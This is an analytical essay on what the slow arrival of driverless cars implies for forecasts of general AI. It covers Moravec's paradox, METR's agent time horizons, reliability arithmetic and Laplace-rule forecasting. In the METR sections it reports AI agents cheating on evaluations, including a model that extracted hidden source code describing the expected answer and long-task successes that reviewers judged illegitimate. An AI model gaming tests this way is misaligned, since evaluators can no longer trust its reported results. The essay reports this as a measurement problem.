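Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a reason to think that general AI is much harder. Baby animals and tiny insects can cross unfamiliar ground without bumping into things, so driving must be fairly easy. Yet by 2023, companies hadn't matched human drivers, despite all they had spent. If AI struggles with an easy task, researchers probably lack some of the algorithms that harder tasks require.

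Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more cautious about this last step than their phrase "child's play" suggests. They use driving, walking, radiology and the simulation of a worm with 302 neurons to "modestly inform" their estimate of a 60% chance that algorithms for transformative AGI will exist by 2043. Their remark that something is missing from the algorithms is about the worm, which researchers still couldn't get to crawl or eat in simulation after a decade of work. They conclude from driving that early progress isn't strong evidence that a field will overcome all its difficulties.

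Driving also has little influence on their final answer. They multiply ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Two of these concern software, with 60% for algorithms and 40% for a way to train AI faster than people learn. If both were 100%, the answer would be only 1.7%. Most of their pessimism comes from computing costs, chip production, robots, regulation and war.

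The best reply to their argument is that a job can be easy for animals and hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which refined the senses and movement over about a billion years but abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. Seeing a cyclist feels easier than algebra because people don't notice the work their brains do to see.

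If Moravec is right, an insect's success doesn't make driving an easy job for engineers to reproduce. (The driving animals also had an easier task than a taxi does. Nobody has asked a goldfish to go 100 million miles without killing anyone.)

Christiano gave a similar reply in 2023, after losing his bets on driverless taxis. He thought driving could easily be as hard for machines as engineering or science, or harder, because people evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. He denied that he was making excuses after the fact. He wrote that the idea that science is clearly hard and perception probably easy was common in the mid-twentieth century but had gone out of fashion long before 2016.

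Moravec's paradox has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. They mostly study tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so they would see the paradox whether or not it held for tasks in general. Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a skill that is hard for machines until deep learning improved it dramatically around 2012.

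This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. But the reply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders depends only on the weaker claim that how easy a task is for animals is a poor guide to how easy it is for machines, and Narayanan's criticism doesn't refute that claim.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used the idea to make a testable forecast. He argued that evolution has most refined the skills that are both old and valuable for survival. People differ little in these skills, so they think of them as easy. Where evolution has refined a skill less, the best people far outperform the typical person. Erdil therefore expected AI to sooner master the skills in which people differ most. In December 2024 he listed these as the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, and some kinds of art and management. He expected AI to take longer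 to do the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

### Old mistakes about intelligence

Mitchell begins her essay with the driverless cars that were supposed to arrive in 2020. She argues that people have been overconfident about AI since the 1950s, partly because of four mistaken assumptions about intelligence. Experts still make these assumptions when they think about general AI, so they are probably overconfident about that too.

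The assumption that best fits driving is that whatever people find easy must be easy for machines. Mitchell quotes a 2016 article by Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, who wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". That year, Baidu promised to mass-produce autonomous vehicles within five years. Driving consists largely of such quick judgments, but it requires a great many of them. A car that made one judgment a second and got 99.9% of them right would complete a 17-minute drive without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

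Another assumption is that success in a narrow area is a first step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. The fallacy doesn't fit the carmakers very well, because they weren't trying to build a general intelligence and thought they could do without one. It fits people who took a flawless demonstration ride and concluded that the product was nearly finished, but their mistake was only about driving.

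Mitchell also criticizes "wishful mnemonics", names that imply a program has an ability its makers only hope it has. "Full self-driving" is a good example, and Mitchell complains about attempts to redefine the term so that existing cars would qualify. Such names probably misled customers more than engineers, who knew how often the cars needed help.

The remaining assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine can have it without a body. This matters for how driverless cars could acquire common sense, even though they already have sensors and move through the world. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, cites evidence from developmental psychology that people learn by interacting with their surroundings. Koopman could sense that something was wrong with a dog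 standing on its hind legs partly because he had lived among dogs and leashes. A driverless taxi has no such experience, but its makers can now give it some of this knowledge through models trained on text and images.

Even where Mitchell's diagnosis is right, it supports later forecasts for only some of the abilities that general AI needs. People who underestimate driving because it feels easy to them may, by the same mistake, overestimate how hard science is for machines. Correcting the mistake would mean expecting household robots later but mathematical discoveries sooner. Mitchell herself notes that complex mathematical problems, chess and translation had proved relatively easy for machines.

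Her own examples show how hard it is to identify these mistakes in advance. In 2021 she listed "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her examples of first-step thinking also included a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3's successors now write software and help prove theorems, which is a lot of progress from that step. But the progress may not continue all the way to general intelligence, and people who think a mathematical proof shows that general AI is close may be making the mistake Dreyfus described.

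### A teenager's twenty hours

In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University in April, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun asked why AI could pass the bar exam and prove theorems while he still had no Level 5 car. He pointed out that a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Driving systems needed "millions or billions" of labeled examples and still drove less reliably than people, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). LeCun concludes that teenagers have a model of how the world works, which current systems lack.

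LeCun uses "a model of the world" to mean a way to predict an action's result without trying it, so that a learner doesn't have to hit a cyclist to know what would happen. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on his proposal, describes common sense as the use of such models to fill in what a person can't see or remember.

In LeCun's design, a network turns images into a simplified description of the scene, predicts how each possible action would change it, and searches for the actions that lead to the best result. The description omits details that nobody could predict. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his example of a dropped bottle. Anyone can predict that it will fall and might splash, but not what every droplet will do.

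LeCun thinks language models can't acquire this kind of understanding from text. He has a commercial interest, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop the alternative, according to Brown University (2026).

The comparison is flawed because a teenager has already spent seventeen years learning about the world before the first driving lesson. According to LeCun's own slides, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a typical large language model. At the same rate, a seventeen-year-old has been awake for about 68,000 hours.

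Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving, which is more than 22,000 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice but less than seven times the teenager's 68,000 waking hours. The comparison is rough, since children spend few of their waking hours watching traffic, and Waymo's models received lists of objects instead of images. Still, most of the apparent gap comes from counting all of the machine's training but only the teenager's driving practice.

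LeCun would accept much of this, because he uses the four-year-old to argue that AI should learn from the physical world. But the teenager shows only that someone who already knows a lot about the world can learn to drive quickly, and deep learning may be able to produce such a learner too. V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind LeCun favors, trained on a million hours of video. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, its developers then needed less than 62 hours of robot video to get robot arms to pick up and place objects in two labs where they had collected no data. That task is far simpler than driving, but V-JEPA 2 is a deep learning model. If LeCun is right, the problem lies with language models, and deep learning may still be part of the solution.

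It also takes more than 20 hours to become a good driver. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) notes that Virginia requires 45 hours of supervised practice and that about half the learners in one study there did more. Even so, according to the report, crash risk rises significantly when teenagers begin to drive alone and stays high for the first few months. A company whose driverless taxis drove like new teenage drivers would probably lose its permits.

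Slow learning also matters less for a machine because engineers can copy the result. Waymo can install the same software in every car, while each teenager has to learn separately. The 447,000 hours come to about 22 hours per car when divided among the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027.

LeCun's argument is stronger for unfamiliar physical jobs. He says any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher without training, but no robot can yet do this as well. If each new household or workshop job needs its own huge set of examples, copying software won't help much until someone has collected them.

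### Slow change where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on the economy will take decades, even if AI itself improves quickly. They don't predict when someone will invent general AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes society only when people use it. Researchers have to develop a method, companies have to turn it into a product, and people and organizations have to change how they work. In safety-critical work, companies can't speed up this process by running many more trials, because each one might hurt somebody. The chess program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice, while driverless cars have needed more than two decades. They therefore expect slow change wherever mistakes are dangerous.

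An example from medicine suggests that this isn't limited to cars. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

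Radiology is a less clear case. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In a 2025 comment quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Narayanan wrote that he knew of no specific task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. Hinton may have been roughly right about what AI would be able to do but wrong to expect that it would reduce the need for radiologists.

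Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety has determined which driverless car companies succeed. Waymo was cautious and now leads the American market, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and left. It is hard to be confident that caution made the difference with so few companies, especially since Waymo also had a very rich parent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies that try to skip the slow work of making their products safe tend to fail.

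For most of the delay, there were no driverless cars ready to adopt, which weakens driving as an example of slow adoption. The eleven years between the start of Google's project and Waymo's Phoenix service went mostly into making the cars good enough. Waymo then took six years to expand from Phoenix to ten metropolitan areas. Only those six years were a delay between having a working product and using it widely, and the cars were still improving during that time.

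A more serious objection is that most intellectual work isn't safety-critical. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption there too. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In April 2025 they described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Infobae reported in October 2026 that by September, Claude was writing over 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). An AI company will adopt its own product faster than an ordinary business will, but this is still a large change in seventeen months, and it happened in work where people can usually find and fix a mistake before it does harm.

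*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but says Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. They answer some of their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect even rapid progress to have slow effects. That position is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect general AI itself to be late, so someone could accept their whole argument and still expect general AI in two years.

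### What arrived first

These arguments imply different things about which abilities AI should gain first, so we can compare them with what happened by the end of 2026.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Complexity theorists had been looking for a proof since the late 1970s, before Carnegie Mellon's first self-driving truck.

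AI was also getting better at deciding what to investigate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared the model Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

At the end of October, Waymo was still serving limited areas of 15 US cities. Nobody had a Level 5 car.

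| Claim | Order it implies | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brooks: a general AI could drive | None, except that complete general AI can't precede Level 5 | Still holds; neither exists |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: driving is child's play | Driving well before science and engineering | Wrong for Level 5, partly right for taxis |
| Mitchell: easy things are hard for machines | Mathematics before conversation, driving and housework | Wrong for conversation, mostly right for the rest |
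| LeCun: current AI lacks a model of the world | Exams and proofs before Level 5 and housework | Right so far |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: dangerous work changes slowly | Wide use first where mistakes are cheap | Right so far |

Driving came fairly early, though, if the test is the first useful service that works without constant supervision. Waymo opened in Phoenix two years before ChatGPT appeared and more than four years before the first version of Claude Code. Driving fell behind afterward, when language models took on one kind of work after another while Waymo added cities a few at a time.

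The comparison also uses different standards for driving and mathematics. A Waymo drives more safely than the average person within its area, while the November proofs answered a question that the best mathematicians had been unable to resolve for over forty years. This makes driving look further behind than it would if it were compared with, say, an AI that can do an average student's algebra homework.

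Erdil's December 2024 forecast has held up well. Mathematics, AI research and software have changed much more than plumbing or surgery. Evolution is one possible explanation, but Narayanan suggested another in January 2026. He wrote that AI still couldn't replace human experts at open-ended reasoning, such as in law or scientific research, and that the obstacle might be a lack of "verifiers", meaning ways to get quick and accurate feedback on an answer.

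A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the right form, failed attempts harm nobody, and one success is enough. A driverless taxi, by contrast, gets slow and incomplete feedback, its failures can kill people, and it has to succeed every time. Even the research tasks in *TasteVal* had measurable results. So AI may have become good at mathematics before driving because mathematics is easy to check, regardless of how evolution shaped our brains.

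The two explanations lead to different forecasts for work such as running a company or planning a legal case. These skills are recent and people vary enormously at them, so Erdil's reasoning suggests that AI should master them fairly soon. But a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out. If feedback is what matters, this work could lag behind mathematics for some of the same reasons that driving did. The results from 2026 don't settle which explanation is better.

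### Where the inference still holds

The delay in driverless cars is weak evidence that general AI is far off for most intellectual work. Someone who thought in 2019 that AI had to master driving before it could do original mathematics would have been wrong. The delay is somewhat stronger evidence about intellectual work with slow or ambiguous feedback, although such work doesn't usually require a correct decision every second.

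The comparison with driverless cars applies much better to physical work in places that engineers can't control. A robot that cares for an elderly person at home will, like a driverless car, meet many unusual situations, each of them rare. It will also gain experience slowly and be able to hurt someone, and it will need hands, which a car doesn't. Unless robots can learn from far less experience than cars did, or simulations improve a great deal, forecasters should expect similar delays.

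Some intellectual work is dangerous to get wrong, as driving is, but lacks driving's physical difficulty. An AI might learn to direct air traffic or choose a patient's treatment long before anyone lets it do so unsupervised. For such work, the history of driverless cars is decent evidence about when people will use the AI, but not about when it will be able to do the work.

How much the delay matters therefore depends on how a forecaster defines general AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition requires it to do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people can, including work that needs robots, so the slow progress of driverless cars is relevant. It is much less relevant to an AI that does most intellectual work from a data center. Such an AI could exist before driverless cars can drive everywhere.

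## Do AI agents that work on computers face the same reliability problem?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It doesn't pose the physical danger that a car does, but people still need to be able to trust its work. Karpathy told Patel that the possible harm from a bad program is "almost unbounded", so he expects software that customers depend on to need the same slow march of nines as cars.

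Christiano had argued nearly the opposite in 2023, calling it "pretty ungrounded" to expect reliability to hold back software as much as it held back cars. Even among human jobs, he wrote, driving is known for depending on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the driver mainly has to avoid failing in the rare hard ones. Software engineers can write tests, reread their code and think before they release it, so they don't have to make a long series of snap judgments they can't check.

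Karpathy and Christiano disagree less than this suggests. Karpathy exempts casual programming, and Christiano thinks that people underestimate the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning. Their disagreement hinges on how many of the errors in serious software someone can catch before they do harm. That depends on how often agents fail and on whether a test would catch the failure or a second attempt would fix it.

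### How METR measures agents

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can score automatically. It pays professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. For the rest it relies on estimates or its own test runs. It then runs the agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

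success rate at length *t* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR warns that its professionals come to each task with little background, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

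When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported horizons of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had given the curve the wrong shape and so inflated recent models' 50% horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected figure as about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in May that the best public models of early 2026 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. METR judged that companies' unreleased models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

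The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough that the model failed them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

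In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

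The pace of growth in time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But if the estimates of the times humans take on the tasks were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

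### A half-life for agents

A horizon at 50% or even 80% says little about driving-like work, which needs far more nines. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of length *T*, as a radioactive substance decays:

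success rate at length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

*T* is both the agent's half-life and its 50% horizon. To find the horizon for another success rate *s*, solve for *t*:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*s*)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32*T*, the 99% horizon about *T*/69 and the 99.9% horizon about *T*/690. Once failures are rare, each nine added to the required success rate cuts the longest manageable task to about a tenth of its length.

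The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last column uses METR's curve instead, with *β* set to two-thirds so that the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon in Ord's model | Horizon on METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 1.4 seconds |

At a task length of one hour, an agent would fail about one time in 18 in Ord's model and one time in six on METR's curve. Both failure rates would be too high for a taxi. The bottom two rows are extrapolations, and the figure of 1.4 seconds is too small to mean much. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

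Ord's model also gives a rough way to compare agents with cars. Adding a nine at a fixed task length requires the half-life to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. Under METR's curve, it would take about 18 months. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla was 20 to 30 months, so agents may be gaining nines faster than cars did, if the trend at 50% carries over to high success rates. METR expects it to, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar.

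Ord thought his model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, explained METR's first data well. But the model predicts that 80% horizons should be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, and according to Metavert they have been four to ten times shorter. By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk of failure falls as a task goes on (Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

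Zhao shows that METR's curve can't support this newer conclusion either, because the same curve would appear if some tasks were riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks, and nearly all the ten-hour tasks it completed would be of the safer kind. Someone who assumed a single constant risk would have expected it to complete only 5% of the ten-hour tasks, and might conclude that the agent becomes more careful as it works, even though the risk never changes within any task.

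### Does an agent fail at the same tasks every time?

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving an agent the same task several times. If its mistakes were random, like a driver's momentary lapses, it would often succeed on one run and fail on the next. Outcomes in METR's data are much more consistent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes those data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Zhao reports that a system's runs at the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

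Another 2026 analysis of METR's runs, by Merlet Echavarría, measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. Zhao reports that this horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, which would reduce 12 hours to about five. Under Ord's formula, it would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally risky and the agent's mistakes were random, while it wouldn't shrink at all if the agent always succeeded or always failed at a given task.

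So a large part of an agent's unreliability comes from tasks it can't do, and a smaller part from bad luck on tasks it can. An employer who could tell these tasks apart in advance could give the agent only the ones it handles well, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it fixed a fault. But a task may not look difficult until the agent is halfway through.

A longer task can also make its easy steps harder. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao gave each model a short and a long version of the same problem and compared its accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps every time. Most of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of material in the prompt. The problems were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work, but the results are evidence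 against treating a long task as a series of short ones.

### What a second attempt is worth

An unreliable agent can become dependable if it can try a task many times and a reliable test can pick out a success. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 50% success rate, six tries all fail only 1.6% of the time. At a 1% success rate, 300 tries all fail about 5% of the time, which is the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule for test drives. A driverless car can't benefit from this because it gets only one try.

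Consistent failure makes extra tries much less valuable. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its success rate on the mixed third is 50%. Six tries with a perfect test would then raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, not the 98% that the formula gives. (Trying a different method, or a different model, might help more than repeating the same one.)

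The test also has to be good. Suppose it accepts every correct answer, but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *f* at 10%, an agent that is right on half its tries ends up with a wrong answer 9% of the time, and one that is right on a tenth of its tries ends up with a wrong answer 47% of the time. Allowing more tries doesn't reduce these figures, because each extra try is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the test.

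For mathematical proofs written in a formal language, *f* is close to zero. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, for example, came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, which takes much less work than checking the proof.

Tests for ordinary software are far weaker. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared program, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of the project's conventions. The coding company Cognition built its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) around whether a maintainer would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic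 published in November.

A rejected change does little harm because the maintainer caught the problem. Security flaws are worse because reviewers miss them too. Most tests check that a program does what it should, but a security flaw lets someone do something else that nobody thought to test. The flawed code may stay in use for years before an attacker finds the flaw, and replacing the code then won't recover the data the attacker stole.

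Agents may also learn to pass the test without doing the job. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. A company that accepts whatever passes its tests, without such a review, would have missed them.

### Agents at work

METR's original tasks leave out a lot of ordinary work because a computer has to be able to score them. Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that agents are considerably less reliable on that work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

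Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with the same models' benchmark scores. He finds that 80% horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than the scores suggest at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Ord's formula alone can't explain a gap this large. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, more than four times what Naam's figures imply for OpenAI.

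Some of the gap may come from tasks that are impossible as assigned, perhaps because a researcher forgot to attach a file. If one in ten tasks is impossible, the agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it has to complete all of the others. A person would fail at these tasks too, though they might ask for the missing file.

Agents also do worse at work that only a person can judge. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Neither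 result shows that the models were unreliable in Karpathy's sense, since they may have lacked the ability. But with no automatic test, a company has to pay a skilled person to find out which attempts are good, so repeated attempts quickly become expensive.

### Which jobs are like driving?

Driving requires so much reliability because errors can't be undone, decisions can't be checked quickly, there is little time to act, and almost anything may happen on the road. Other jobs share these four features to different degrees.

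| Occupation | Can errors be undone? | Is there a quick check? | Time to decide | Range of situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi driver | Often not | No | A second or less | Almost unlimited |
| Emergency dispatcher | Often not | No | Seconds to minutes | Almost unlimited |
| Software engineer at a bank | Usually, but not leaked data | For part of the work | Usually days | Wide, and attackers choose some of them |
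| Mathematician writing formal proofs | Yes | Yes | As long as it takes | Narrow once the problem is stated |

Karpathy's argument applies in full to emergency dispatching, which is very like driving even though it requires only a phone and a screen, and no physical skill. A caller may be confused, whispering or speaking another language, and sending the ambulance to the wrong address can kill someone. An AI dispatcher could pass difficult calls to a person, much as Waymo's cars get help from remote staff. But a major storm would produce many difficult calls at once, and the callers couldn't wait as safely as a car at a dark intersection.

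The mathematician is at the other extreme. With a proof checker to catch the failures, nines of reliability hardly matter.

The bank's software engineer is in between, which is the case Karpathy and Christiano were really arguing about. Christiano is right about most of the engineer's work, because if an agent spoils the layout of a web page, a test or a colleague will probably notice, and the bank can restore the old version within minutes. But Karpathy is right about the code that decides who can see an account or move money, where the bank may learn of a mistake only after a theft. The bank could let agents work freely on the first kind of code and require slow human review of the second. It can't always tell the two apart, though, because a change to a harmless-looking page can expose customers' data.

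## How far should the case move a forecast of general AI?

A forecaster who accepts the late arrival of driverless cars as evidence about general AI still has to decide how many years or percentage points it should move the forecast. There are at least three ways to do this, and they give quite different answers.

### Counting the years of failure

Davidson's model, which counts each year of AI research so far as a failed trial, builds on a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. (By general AI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost.) Someone who knows nothing about a kind of trial starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *f* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

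1/(*f* + 2)

At the end of 2026, a forecaster who counts from 1956 has 70 failures, so the chance of general AI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. One who counts from 2012 has 14 failures and gets 1/16, or 6.3%. After *f* failures, the chance over the next *m* years is *m*/(*f* + *m* + 1). The ten-year chance is therefore 12% counting from 1956 and 40% counting from 2012.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is far too optimistic. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Starting the count in 2012 implies the same odds for the first years of deep learning. The 1/16 figure is high mostly because 14 failures aren't enough to correct such an unreasonable starting point.

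Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, 1/*X*. In his preferred version, the chance after *f* failures is 1/(*X* + *f*), which is Laplace's rule when *X* is 2. He favors an *X* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess. The table shows how much the start date then matters.

| Chance in the first year | Next year, counting from 1956 | Next year, counting from 2012 | Next ten years, from 1956 | Next ten years, from 2012 |
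| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 1/16 | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 1/114 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 1/314 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

The start date matters much only to someone who would have given general AI a good chance of arriving almost at once. In his central estimate, Davidson put 85% of the weight on a 1956 start and 15% on 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. He didn't consider 2012. After also counting trials by the growth in researchers and computing power, he arrived at an 8% chance of general AI by 2036.

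He chose the first-year chance partly by looking at 11 ambitious technologies and scientific projects that eventually succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Driving does surprisingly well by this standard. Carnegie Mellon's truck drove itself in 1986, and Waymo opened in Phoenix 34 years later. Driverless cars were late compared with what executives promised, but not compared with how long hard research usually takes. (Davidson's list leaves out projects that never succeeded, and he tries to adjust for this.)

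### Does driving rule out the later start date?

The argument for counting from 2012 is that deep learning began a new regime. A skeptic could answer that deep learning stalled in its first big commercial test, and that it may be just another narrow method, like the expert systems of the 1980s, in which case the count should go back to 1956.

One slow field is weak evidence that deep learning is no better than expert systems, because some fields will probably be slow even if it is better. Suppose, for illustration, that deep learning has ten major uses, each with an independent 20% chance of running at least five years late. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, so a forecaster should expect to find a case like driving. If deep learning had been no better than expert systems, most of its major uses should have disappointed, but translation, conversation, programming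 and mathematics all advanced quickly.

Suppose the forecaster first gave the two start dates equal weight, then lowered the weight on 2012 to 40% because driverless cars arrived late. Under Laplace's rule, the ten-year forecast falls from 26% to 23%. With Davidson's best guess of 1/300, it changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Counting in calendar years also exaggerates how much a later start date leaves out. In another version of Davidson's model, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train a system. By his figures, this amount grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. If it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2012, the pace Sarma and colleagues report, the last 14 years contain only a fifth of the time since 1956 but 40% to 50% of the growth. Starting in 1956 instead of 2012 would therefore roughly double the number of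 failures, whereas counting in calendar years would multiply it by five.

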